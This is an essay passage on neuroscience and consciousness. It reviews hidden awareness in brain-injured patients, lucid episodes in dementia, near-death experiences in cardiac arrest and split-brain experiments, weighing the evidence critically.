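Locked-in syndrome proves that a person can be fully conscious but almost unable to show it. It usually follows a stroke in the front of the pons, which cuts the main motor pathways but spares the tegmentum. The person stays awake and thinks normally but can typically move only the eyes or eyelids. According to *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury*, the correct diagnosis can take months, and in rare cases years. The same article cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose roughly 40 per cent of minimally conscious patients as vegetative.

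Some people lose even their eye movements and become completely locked in. *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025) describes an earlier patient who had two sets of 64 electrodes in the areas of the cortex that control movement. A computer turned the firing rate of his nerve cells into the pitch of a tone, which he learned to raise and lower. He held the tone high or low to answer yes or no, which let him choose letters and words at about 5 bits a minute, roughly the information in five yes-or-no answers.

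A team at Columbia University has tried a similar method in intensive care without surgery. In 2019 the team, led by the neurologist Jan Claassen, found cognitive motor dissociation in 15 per cent of unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries. The study included 104 patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days After Brain Injury*. In newer work, published in the journal Brain and announced by Columbia in October 2026, the team gives patients immediate feedback on their brain activity.

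Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a test in which a patient hears a beeping tone through headphones and a recorded voice asks for a higher or lower one. The patient tries to change the tone by opening and closing their hands, and a bedside computer analyses their EEG in real time and adjusts it. Researchers tested 41 unresponsive patients within days of hospital admission. After a short training period, about one in three could control the tone, including every patient in whom a separate examination had detected cognitive motor dissociation.

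The agreement between the two procedures is encouraging, given how poorly fMRI and EEG agreed in the six-centre study. However, if patients who had failed the separate examination also controlled the tone, the two procedures agree only about those who passed it. The examination might have missed the others, or the tone might have reached its target by chance. The announcement does not give the success rate expected by chance. Controlling a tone also falls short of conversation. Claassen calls the system a first step and hopes that later versions will let patients tell doctors that they are hungry or in pain.

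### A measure that needs no cooperation

A conscious patient who is deaf, has lost language or cannot concentrate will fail every test described so far. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review, explains that researchers therefore looked for a way to test communication within the brain without using the senses or asking the patient to do anything. The best-known measure to come from this work is the perturbational complexity index.

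A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates a small area of cortex. EEG electrodes then record the activity that spreads from that area over about the next 300 milliseconds. Software estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred and marks each place at each moment as active or inactive, which produces a grid of ones and zeros. A compression algorithm, of the kind that shrinks computer files, measures how much the grid can be compressed. The less it can be compressed, the higher the score, so activity must both spread widely and differ from place to place to score high. The score also takes into account how much of the grid was active.

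Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) explain in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that the index's threshold of 0.31 came from healthy people and from people with brain injuries who could communicate. In that group, it perfectly separated wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia from deep sleep and from anaesthesia with three other drugs. Dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia are important tests of whether the index tracks more than responsiveness, because people in those states do not respond but often describe vivid experiences afterwards.

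Earlier researchers had applied the same threshold to 81 patients with disorders of consciousness. About 95 per cent of the minimally conscious patients scored above it. Of 43 vegetative patients, 9 scored above it, 21 scored below it, and 13 had no measurable response to the pulse. Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with 24 patients, and the analysts did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the threshold. Half of the 24 received the pulse at only one place on the cortex, so some scores may be too low.

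The index produces far fewer false negatives in minimally conscious patients than imagery tests do in people who can follow commands. A high score is harder to interpret in someone who never responds. Sinitsyn and colleagues cautiously interpret it as a potential for consciousness. They could follow three of the four high-scoring vegetative patients for six months. One became minimally conscious, and the other two did not improve. Those two might have been conscious throughout but unable to show it, or their cortex might have been able to support consciousness without doing so.

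The index still depends partly on reports, because researchers used them to decide which states in the original group were conscious. Someone who wakes from deep sleep and reports nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it. The echo also comes from the cortex, so if Merker is right that a brainstem can sustain experience without a cortex, a low score would not show that a patient feels nothing.

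### Following a command and having an experience

In NewYork-Presbyterian's *New Study Highlights Understanding of Brain Activity in Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, Schiff argues that patients who follow imagery commands must be able to focus attention and keep a task in mind. They must also understand the instruction and act on it when they hear it. In Block's terms, this is good evidence of access consciousness, since the patients use what they hear to control what they do. It is less direct evidence of phenomenal consciousness, because a brain could conceivably do all this without experiencing anything.

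The same doubt applies to a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand on request, and doctors accept that as a sign of awareness. The scan detects the same sort of response before it would reach the muscles. Someone who accepts the squeeze but rejects the scan would need a reason to think that moving a muscle adds evidence of experience. Doctors do have a practical reason to trust the squeeze more, because they can see it, whereas a positive scan depends on a statistical analysis that might be wrong.

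A stronger challenge comes from evidence that an unconscious brain can do more with language than most people assumed. In May 2026, a team at Baylor College of Medicine published a study in Nature of seven people under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. The team used fine probes to record hundreds of single neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory. Nautilus' *Your Brain Can Learn Things When You’re Unconscious* reports that three of the patients heard repeated tones with an occasional odd one, and four heard a podcast.

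Over ten minutes, the neurons got better at telling odd tones from ordinary ones. Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* reports that, during the podcasts, some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs. The firing also reflected how close words are in meaning, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to "pen", and the activity carried predictions of the next word. None of the patients remembered hearing anything. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* concludes that understanding and predicting language do not require consciousness, but it warns that the results come from one brain region and one type of anaesthesia.

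The patients did not remember the podcast, but they could have experienced it and then forgotten it. Their main drug was propofol. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes 25 volunteers who kept responding after a dose too low to put them to sleep. The drug weakened communication between the hippocampus and another part of the cortex, and this was related to how well the volunteers remembered afterwards. The surgical patients, however, had a full anaesthetic, and the complexity index falls below its threshold during propofol anaesthesia. They were probably unconscious, so the recordings are good evidence that the brain can process the meaning of words without awareness.

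This weakens any test that only plays speech to a patient and looks for a normal response. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who follow commands from those whose brains process language without evidence that they do so consciously. The anaesthetised patients did nothing on request. Their neurons responded to each word, whereas a patient who passes an imagery test produces brain activity that is more than a response to the sound, sustains it in silence and stops when told to. Blindsight is some reason for caution about imagery tests too, but people with blindsight are otherwise awake and aware, and they usually have to be pressed to guess. Following commands for several minutes remains strong evidence of experience, provided the result is not due to chance.

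### What the patients' brains have in common

These cases mainly show that behaviour is a poor measure of awareness, and they provide much less evidence about where consciousness resides. According to Healthcare in Europe, Claassen's team found evidence that cognitive motor dissociation results from a breakdown in communication between the regions that handle higher thought and those that control the muscles. But in patients who pass an imagery test, the arousal pathways from the brainstem must still work well enough to keep them awake, signals from the ears must still reach the areas that understand speech, and those areas must still be able to influence the ones that plan or imagine movement.

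The test selects for these connections. A conscious patient who could not understand speech would fail, and researchers would not count that patient as aware. Patients need working language areas to pass because the instructions are in words, so finding those areas intact in every patient who passes would not show that consciousness needs language. The same is true of the areas for imagining movement, which a person could presumably lose and still feel pain or see a face. Comparing patients who pass with those who fail would partly map the requirements of the test. The complexity index avoids this bias, but it gives one number for the spread of activity across the cortex and does not identify which part of that activity produces experience.

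## Reports of clear awareness in severe dementia and cardiac arrest

Some reports describe people who thought clearly late in dementia or while their hearts had stopped, when the state of their brains should have made it impossible. If awareness returned or persisted without the brain function it is thought to need, that would be the strongest evidence against consciousness depending on the brain. To show this, a report must establish both that the person was aware and that the function was missing at the same moment.

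### Lucidity late in dementia

Some people with severe dementia unexpectedly begin to talk sensibly and recognise their families, usually for a short time. In 2019, George Mashour and his colleagues named this paradoxical lucidity, which they defined narrowly as meaningful communication from someone assumed to have permanently lost the capacity for it because of a progressive dementia. *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?* (Peterson, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) treats terminal lucidity, an episode shortly before death, as a subtype of paradoxical lucidity.

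Michael Nahm and the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson helped to revive interest in these episodes in 2009. In 2012, they and two colleagues collected 83 case reports from 250 years of medical literature. Some reports included a diagnosis and the length of the episode, but others included little more than the fact that a patient had improved and then died. Two later studies of patients with various illnesses found six episodes in 100 consecutive deaths at a New Zealand hospice and six in the records of 338 deaths at a Korean hospital.

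Batthyány and Greyson (2021), in *Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death*, surveyed relatives and professional caregivers who had witnessed an episode of clear awareness within the past year, and received reports on 124 patients with dementia. About two thirds of the patients had previously been unresponsive or unconscious most of the time, yet witnesses rated the speech of 79 per cent as clear, coherent and "just about normal" during the episode. Of the 123 patients for whom the timing was known, 69 died within a day and only eight lived for more than a week.

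These figures probably exaggerate the link with death. The survey recruited partly through hospices and palliative care units, where many patients die soon anyway, and 45 respondents found it through publications or lectures on terminal lucidity. Batthyány and Greyson reply that people recruited in other ways reported almost as few episodes unconnected with death (4 per cent, against 2 per cent).

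Griffin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and describing a typology of lucid episodes*, found a much weaker link between lucid episodes and imminent death. They surveyed members of an American online community interested in dementia research, and 61 per cent of the 480 caregivers who replied had witnessed an episode. Bereaved caregivers described 279 episodes in detail. Only 18 per cent of these happened within a week of death, and in 48 per cent the patient lived for more than six months afterwards. The patient's words made complete sense in about half of the episodes.

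Episodes like these may be common, but it is hard to know how many are remarkable. In a national survey, *Prevalence and Patterns of Unexpected Lucidity Among Deeply Forgetful Patients* (2026), 43.6 per cent of 5,940 observers reported unexpected lucidity. According to *Lucidity*, a 2026 review, health workers report far fewer episodes than families do and apply stricter criteria. Griffin and colleagues suggest that relatives who visit rarely may see meaning in fluctuations that daily companions overlook. Grief can also change how people remember a last conversation. Batthyány and Greyson found that relatives and professionals gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but they obtained medical details or a second witness in only 17 cases.

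Newer studies depend less on memory. In *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025) asked the caregivers of 151 patients to keep a log. Ninety-three of them recorded a total of 267 lucid events. A log shortens the delay between an event and its report, but the caregiver still decides what counts as lucid, and only 11 per cent of eligible patients took part. Researchers in Wisconsin have observed patients directly, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New Publication on Lucid Episodes in Advanced Dementia!* (2025) announced. In 2026 members of the same group used a statistical method to search transcripts of patients' speech for lucid episodes, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New Publication* (2026) describes. Transcripts let other people judge what a patient said, but not what the brain was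 doing. A trial listed in DecenTrialz's *Paradoxical Lucidity in Severe End-Stage Dementia* would add video and EEG.

### Why lucidity might return

The simplest explanation is that part of the disability in severe dementia is reversible. The disease kills nerve cells, but it may also stop surviving networks from working properly, and these networks might recover for an hour or a day. In Duke University School of Medicine's *When the Fog Lifts*, the researcher Heather Whitson argues that the patients must still have had their memories but been unable to reach them. Scientific American's *“Awakenings” in Advanced Dementia Patients Hint at Untapped Brain Reserves* describes one way networks might recover. A chemical such as GABA could make a network more active by suppressing the cells that were suppressing it.

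Tollock and colleagues identified music, anniversaries, emotional distress and changes in medication as possible triggers. Medication fits this explanation well, because a drug can change how surviving cells behave but cannot replace lost ones within hours. But nobody has yet shown which mechanism operates during an episode.

The best argument that clear thought can occur without the necessary brain function is that some patients seem to recover too fully for ordinary fluctuations to explain. Batthyány and Greyson point out that such fluctuations in advanced dementia rarely restore memory, orientation and conversation together. But a witness who hears a few clear sentences cannot tell how much has returned, and the surveys did not measure how much of each patient's brain could still work. Cases of people with one hemisphere or severe hydrocephalus show that the amount of brain tissue predicts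 ability poorly. Most of the patients were also awake before their episodes, so they probably regained memory and speech rather than consciousness itself. The reports are good evidence that doctors can mistake a reversible loss for a permanent one, but they are not evidence that anyone thought clearly without the necessary brain function.

### Memories from cardiac arrest

Cardiac arrest seems to offer a better test because it stops the blood supply to the whole brain. Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel (2025) report in *Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain* that the waking rhythms of the EEG disappear after an average of 6.5 seconds and the trace becomes flat within 10 to 30 seconds. They also report that 6 to 20 per cent of survivors in several studies described a near-death experience. These experiences often include a feeling of peace, a sense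 of leaving the body, a bright light or a meeting with dead relatives.

Sam Parnia, a resuscitation researcher at New York University, led two large studies called AWARE. The first covered 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of 101 survivors interviewed in full, nine had a near-death experience, and two of these described seeing and hearing events from their resuscitation. Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Study*, published by the Society for Psychical Research, says the study produced no blinded confirmation of what anyone reported seeing.

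*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) describes the second study, AWARE II, which took place at 25 sites. Staff brought a tablet computer that showed an image and headphones that played sounds to the resuscitation, so that researchers could ask the patient about them later. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven of those interviewed reported memories or perceptions suggesting consciousness, but the categories in the paper's summary add up to 13 people: six with a near-death experience, three with dream-like experiences, two who remembered emerging from coma during chest compressions, and two who remembered emerging afterwards.

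Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sounds. That nobody identified the image is weak evidence against seeing from outside the body, because so few survivors claim to have seen anything. If 2 per cent do, as in the first study, 28 interviews would produce an average of 0.56 such cases (28 × 0.02), and any such person would also have had to notice the tablet. The one correct identification of the sounds is equally weak evidence for awareness, since it could have been a guess, and a patient receiving chest compressions might hear normally.

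AWARE II also recorded EEG during resuscitation, and obtained readable traces from 53 patients (not the same people as the 53 survivors). Almost half of the traces were flat or suppressed. The others sometimes showed delta, theta or alpha waves, as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although oxygen levels in the brain averaged 43 per cent (60 to 80 is normal). Parnia and colleagues suggest that these waves may be a marker of lucid experience. Greyson and van Lommel (2024), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, object that only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data and neither had explicit memories, so no recording could be matched to a memory. They also doubt that the team could fully separate brain waves from muscle activity and the effects of chest compressions.

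Their objection is correct, and delta waves are typical of deep sleep. But if even some of the recordings are genuine, the brain can be active during a long resuscitation, so nobody can assume that a survivor who remembers something had no brain activity at the time.

### Fast activity in dying brains

In 2013 the physiologist Jimo Borjigin and her colleagues looked for brain activity that might explain near-death experiences. They stopped the hearts of nine rats and, within the next 30 seconds, recorded a burst of gamma waves, which are fast rhythms above about 25 cycles a second. At its peak, gamma made up more than half of the remaining EEG power, compared with less than 5 per cent in waking rats. Greyson and others replied that total power had collapsed, so gamma was only a larger share of very little power. This undermines the idea of a hyperactive brain, but the gamma waves in different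 regions also became unusually well coordinated, which a fall in total power does not explain.

Borjigin's team then examined four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023) report that gamma activity began to surge in two of them within seconds of withdrawal. At some frontal and central electrodes, gamma power rose to between 2 and 391 times its earlier level. Gamma-range communication also increased where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, in the part of the cortex that posterior theories link most closely to experience.

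Both patients had a history of seizures, but their scalp recordings showed none in their last hours. Muscle activity contaminated one patient's recording, and removing that signal reduced the gamma surge but did not eliminate it. More importantly, neither patient lived to say whether they had experienced anything. Gamma activity can also increase in deep sleep and under propofol, so the surge alone does not show that the patients were conscious. Xu and colleagues accept that the surge may be a by-product of dying.

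The surge also began while the patients' hearts were still beating and their oxygen was running out. Angeli-Faez and colleagues argue that such recordings reveal little about a sudden arrest, which cuts off blood to the brain within seconds. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes a closer comparison, an 87-year-old patient whose EEG recording continued through cardiac arrest. After the arrest, the absolute power of the patient's gamma waves fell, but their share of the remaining activity rose. These studies make it plausible that a dying brain can briefly support experience, but none has linked the recorded activity to a near-death experience.

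### The timing problem

Survivors usually describe their experiences days or longer after the arrest. A memory of floating above one's body during resuscitation does not show that the experience happened then. The brain could have produced it at another time, and critics have proposed that this happens just before the person loses consciousness, as blood flow returns, or during later recovery.

Angeli-Faez and colleagues, who think the reports support the transmission view, give several reasons to doubt that near-death experiences happen before people lose consciousness. If they did, people who had them should often remember the start of the emergency, but they rarely do. In a study of 1,595 cardiac patients, 10 per cent of those whose hearts had stopped reported a near-death experience, compared with 1 per cent of those with other serious heart conditions. These experiences are also no more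 common after short periods of unconsciousness than after long ones.

The first reply makes an experience before the arrest less likely. The others do not rule out an experience during recovery, because only people whose hearts have stopped go through recovery from an arrest, and even someone who was unconscious for a long time has to wake up. A vivid memory can also be wrong about when something happened, or whether it happened at all. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, interviewed a man who remembered a nurse trying three times to take blood from his wrist after his operation, but the nurse told him she had not tried.

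Critics also point out that a flat scalp EEG does not mean that all brain activity has stopped, because scalp electrodes can miss small or deep areas of activity. According to *Lapses of the Heart*, a 2023 study of survivors, some parts of the brain may have no blood flow during and soon after an arrest while neighboring parts have low or even increased flow, which could allow brief local activity.

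Defenders can fairly answer that any activity hidden from the EEG would have to be capable of supporting a rich, orderly experience. Most theories of consciousness require coordinated activity across large areas of cortex, and recordings of the brain's responses to sounds and touch suggest that severe loss of blood flow impairs the brainstem and thalamus too. A vivid experience several minutes into a complete loss of blood flow, at normal body temperature, would therefore be very hard to explain. So when the experience happened matters more than what a flat EEG might have missed.

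If the brain was not working, it is unclear how it stored an experience that the person later recalled. Someone who thinks consciousness continued without the brain also has to explain how the memory entered the brain afterwards.

### Cases with confirmed details

An accurate description of an event with a known time could help show when the experience happened. Janice Holden reviewed 107 reports of people who perceived their surroundings while unresponsive, and judged 92 per cent of them completely accurate. However, independent sources confirmed only about a third of the reports, and people are more likely to repeat and publish a striking success than a mistake.

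Pam Reynolds's case is the best monitored. Surgeons cooled her to about 16 °C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head to operate on an aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery. Her EEG was flat, and her brainstem did not respond to clicks from speakers in her ears. She later described a conversation about her small blood vessels and said that "Hotel California" was playing when she returned to her body. The surgical record confirmed the conversation, and a neurosurgeon confirmed the song.

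But none of her confirmed details dates from the time when her brain was without blood. As Angeli-Faez and colleagues acknowledge, the conversation took place before her circulation stopped, and the song played after it had restarted. They argue that she was probably aware in between because she described one continuous experience. They also find it odd that she heard the conversation but didn't mention the clicks. The speakers playing the clicks do make it harder to believe that she heard the conversation in the ordinary way, but patients can sometimes become aware under anaesthesia, and a story can feel continuous even if it joins two separate periods.

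In a Dutch case from 2001, a man correctly described both the room where staff had resuscitated him and how a nurse had removed his dentures while he was in a coma. In the first AWARE study, another man described his resuscitation, and his records confirmed that staff had used an automated defibrillator. Both accounts match events during an arrest more closely than Reynolds's does. But nobody recorded either man's brain activity, and the second man received chest compressions immediately, so some blood was probably reaching his brain. Touch, hearing and reasonable guesses could supply some of the details. They explain the Dutch patient's description of the room less easily, but that description rests on what he and the nurse remembered.

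Proponents have tried to grade such evidence. In *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale*, Greyson, Long and colleagues (2025) score cases on eight criteria, including how soon someone investigated, whether a witness confirmed the details and whether the person could have perceived them through the ordinary senses. They admit that many cases lack precise timing. A case can also earn credit for perceptions during cardiac arrest without a recording of brain activity, so it can score as strong even when no one knows whether the brain was active at the time.

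No reported case meets the conditions that would make it decisive. Researchers would have to choose a target at random, hide it from the staff and the patient's senses, and display it only for a recorded interval. Measurements would have to show that the patient's brain had no blood flow or relevant activity throughout that interval, preferably with electrodes inside the skull as well as on the scalp. The patient would then have to identify the target before anyone who knew it could give a hint. Other teams would have to repeat the result often enough to rule out chance and error.

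Planned operations could allow a closer test than emergencies, because surgeons know in advance when they will stop the circulation. Ross and colleagues tried this with 36 patients cooled to about 20 °C for heart or lung surgery. Headphones played the words "apple", "pear" and "banana" while a tablet showed images. None of the 35 patients interviewed remembered the words or images. Three named the right fruits when asked to pick three at random, but many people would think of these fruits first. Three others had memories related to the procedure, including one who remembered a conversation with God about whether to go to "the bad place or good place". The team obtained usable EEG from only nine patients, who did not include any of the three with memories.

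## Experiments on people whose hemispheres were separated

A callosotomy cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 to 250 million fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, but leaves both hemispheres working. Surgeons first performed it in the early 1940s to stop epileptic seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. They now perform it rarely, mainly for drop seizures, in which a person suddenly loses muscle tone and falls.

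The operation usually spares several smaller bundles between the hemispheres, including the anterior commissure, and leaves the brainstem intact, so it does not divide the whole brain. *Split-Brain* (2020), a review by de Haan, Corballis and other researchers from both sides of the current debate, points out that the superior colliculus in the midbrain combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. The surgeons who operated on the best-known early patients, in California, also aimed to cut the anterior commissure. Gazzaniga, a psychologist who tested many of these patients, later wrote that researchers had presumed both cuts were complete.

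After they recover, split-brain patients seem ordinary. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, their IQ and sense of self stay the same, and they don't notice their field of view shrinking. Some patients have strange symptoms at first, such as a hand that seems to move by itself, but *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity* notes that several of these can improve without treatment. In the 1940s, extensive tests found so little wrong with patients that the function of the corpus callosum was a puzzle.

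Experiments on animals gave the first clear answer, as the neuroscientist Roger Sperry recounts in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (Sperry, 1977). In one of them, Colwyn Trevarthen used polarising filters to show different pictures to the two hemispheres of a split-brain monkey. One hemisphere saw food follow the choice of a circle but not a cross, and the other saw the reverse. The monkey usually worked with one hand and learned the rule that matched what the hemisphere controlling that hand saw. When Trevarthen restricted its vision to the other hemisphere and made it use the other hand, he found that it had also learned the opposite rule.

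### Sending information to one hemisphere

An experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere of a human patient by asking the patient to stare at a central point and flashing the picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. The picture then reaches only the opposite hemisphere. When the patient handles an unseen object, the details of its shape go to the hemisphere opposite the hand. Sound is harder to confine because each ear sends signals to both hemispheres. Sperry's team played different sounds to the two ears at once, which seems to suppress the weaker signal that each ear sends to the hemisphere on its own side.

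In a typical trial from the 1960s, the experimenter flashed a picture of an object on the left and asked the patient what it was. He said he had seen nothing. He then used his left hand to pick the pictured object from a set. The right hemisphere had received the picture and could control the fingers of the left hand. But speech depended on the left hemisphere, which had not received the picture and could no longer get it through the corpus callosum. When the picture appeared on the right, the patient named it easily.

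Touch gives similar results. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller describes patients who cannot name a comb in their left hand but run it through their hair if someone tells them to use what they are holding. Such failures are known as the disconnection syndrome, in which patients do well when one hemisphere both receives the information and controls the response, but badly when the information has to cross between hemispheres.

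When the early patients said they saw "nothing", they may have noticed that something had appeared on the left but been unable to tell what it was. De Haan and colleagues report that all the patients tested so far can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and indicate where it was, even in words. Reports from people with blindsight are similarly hard to interpret, because their answers also change with what the experimenter asks them to report.

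### Invented explanations

Patients often explain actions whose cause they cannot know. Gazzaniga describes the best-known example in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to his left, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. When they asked why his left hand had chosen the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

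The correct answer was the snow, but only the right hemisphere had received that picture. The patient answered at once and did not say he was unsure. Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter and places it in the left hemisphere.

He thinks the same process leads people to look for patterns in random events. In one experiment, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order, and people had to guess where it would appear next. Someone who always guessed the top would be right 80 per cent of the time. People instead tried to work out the sequence and were right only 68 per cent of the time, the score expected from guessing the top on 80 per cent of trials and the bottom on the rest (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). When the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient controlled the guesses, the patient kept choosing the top.

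The invented explanations make it risky to rely on what patients say about themselves. A patient who says he feels like the same single person may be right, but he would probably say so even if he had no access to some of what was happening in his right hemisphere.

The right hemisphere is hard to question directly because its grasp of language varies so much. Sperry reports that two of the California patients, tested through the right hemisphere alone, understood spoken words as well as an average 11-year-old and an average 16-year-old respectively, only two years behind their left hemispheres. Gazzaniga came to regard the first patients as unusual and thinks most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even basic language. Thirteen years after surgery, one of his later patients, JW, began to talk about pictures shown to his right hemisphere. When a split-brain patient fails to follow a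 spoken instruction with the left hand, poor comprehension in the right hemisphere may therefore contribute, along with the missing connection.

### Exchange without the corpus callosum

Some information does reach the other hemisphere. Sperry found that emotion spreads quickly from one hemisphere to the other, presumably through the brainstem. Johnson (1980) reported that some patients could compare certain pictures on the left and right if both were near the point they were staring at, and could describe aloud some features of pictures on the left. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients can also judge whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. They see movement when a dot on one side vanishes and another appears on the other side.

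Other apparent exchanges have turned out to be illusions. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient and "arrow" to the other, and he drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when they tried "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraping tool rather than a skyscraper. They concluded that each hemisphere had guided the drawing hand in turn, so the two ideas were combined only on the paper. A single hemisphere could combine words, though. After his right hemisphere received "fire" and then "arm", the patient drew a rifle with his left hand.

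The hemispheres can also work separately at the same time. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Steven Luck in which patients searched a display for a target. The patients found the target about twice as fast when the display covered both sides of the visual field as when it was all on one side, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half. Healthy people were no faster with the divided display. In another experiment, patients could remember two different sequences of patterns, one on each side, which healthy people could not. Yet Gazzaniga reports that the harder one hemisphere worked, the worse the other did at a second task, so the hemispheres probably share some limited resource.

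### The Amsterdam experiments

Jarrett (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that much of the early evidence for divided minds was descriptive. So Yair Pinto, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues spent several years testing two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. In *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville et al., 2017), they asked the patients to report whether something had appeared, where it was, which way it was tilted or what it was, either aloud or with the left or right hand.

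Pinto and colleagues found that the patients knew whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and reported its location, tilt and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. On the textbook account, they should have been able to respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand, and to one on the right only with the right hand or in words.

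The patients also rated their confidence. A patient who answers correctly but thinks he is guessing may be using information without experiencing it, as people with blindsight may do. Pinto and colleagues took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception, so they looked separately at the trials on which the patients were highly confident. The form of the answer made no difference on those trials either.

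Pinto and colleagues did confirm one classic finding, that the patients could not compare something on the left with something on the right, although they could respond to each alone. They concluded that the operation divides visual perception but does not create two conscious perceivers. Critics have disputed both what the patients could do and whether this conclusion follows from it.

The side a picture appeared on did affect how well the patients performed. De Haan and colleagues explain that one patient matched pictures to one another much better when they appeared on the left, and matched them to words much better when they appeared on the right. He kept the advantage on the left even when he answered in words or with his right hand. So the result depended on which hemisphere was suited to the task, not on which one normally controls the response.

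In 1972 Jerre Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry had already found something similar with pictures made from halves of two different faces. When patients matched such a picture to a whole face, they mostly chose the one that matched the left half, whichever hand they used. When they named the face, they usually named the one on the right. Sperry's team, however, took these results as evidence of two separate perceptions.

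The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) says that Pinto planned to test more patients, whose numbers were falling rapidly. A later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, tested DDC again, this time on whether two shapes were the same or different. Its results suggest that automatic processing was split between his hemispheres, but that he seemed able to combine the two sides when the task forced him to make a deliberate judgement. This is an exception to the usual failure to compare across the midline, but it comes from a single patient.

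### How the answers could reach the wrong side

Pinto's critics accept that patients can answer in ways the textbook account rules out. They offer three explanations that do not require a single conscious perceiver, and more than one may be correct.

Volz and colleagues point out that visual pathways through the midbrain, beneath the cortex, could carry rough information about an object's location from one hemisphere to the other. This would explain why patients locate flashes so well but cannot compare complex shapes. Pinto might accept this explanation but reply that these pathways are part of what keeps the patient's mind unified.

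A hemisphere also has rough control of the upper arm on its own side, which may be enough for pointing. If a patient points with his right arm to a flash on the left, the right hemisphere might both detect the flash and guide the arm, without any information crossing between the hemispheres. When experimenters flashed "hot" to JW's right hemisphere and "dog" to his left, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, which suggests that the left hemisphere had taken control of the left hand to draw the dog. De Haan and colleagues caution that nobody has shown exactly how much one hemisphere alone can do with the hand on its own side.

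A hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side cannot explain spoken answers about things on the left. Volz and colleagues favour cueing as the explanation, in which an action controlled by one hemisphere gives information to the other. A tiny movement of the eyes or face might do this without an observer noticing. Experimenters once flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient, Joe. He guessed numbers aloud until he said the right one, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. Joe may have known the number already and found it hard to say, but the pointing shows how a cue could work.

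Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard found stronger evidence in a patient called LB. When they flashed a digit from 2 to 9 on his left, he could say which it was, but the time he took rose linearly with the size of the digit. LB explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Counting should take longer for an 8 than for a 3, but a direct signal identifying the digit should not. When he and another patient had only two digits to choose between, they answered 200 to 300 milliseconds more slowly for digits on the left than on the right.

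The fewer the possible answers, the less information a cue has to carry. One yes-or-no signal is enough to choose between two options, and three are enough to identify one of eight digits. Naming an unexpected picture from thousands of possibilities would need a much richer signal, so success would be hard to explain by a twitch of the face.

Pinto and colleagues answered that cueing should take time, yet their patients responded about as quickly with either hand to a stimulus on either side. Volz and colleagues replied that patients who had the operation many years earlier could have become very fast at cueing, and that a hemisphere controlling the same-side arm would need no cue at all. Control of the same-side arm would not explain the spoken answers, and Pinto and colleagues did not report response times for those. The patients' confidence ratings make blind guessing unlikely but do not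 rule out cueing, because someone who has learned to rely on a clear cue might also feel confident.

Pinto's results therefore refute the simple textbook rule, at least for these two patients, but they do not show that information from both sides reaches a single perceiver. To test that, researchers would have to record eye and muscle movements, use large sets of possible answers and time the spoken responses.

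### New patients in Germany

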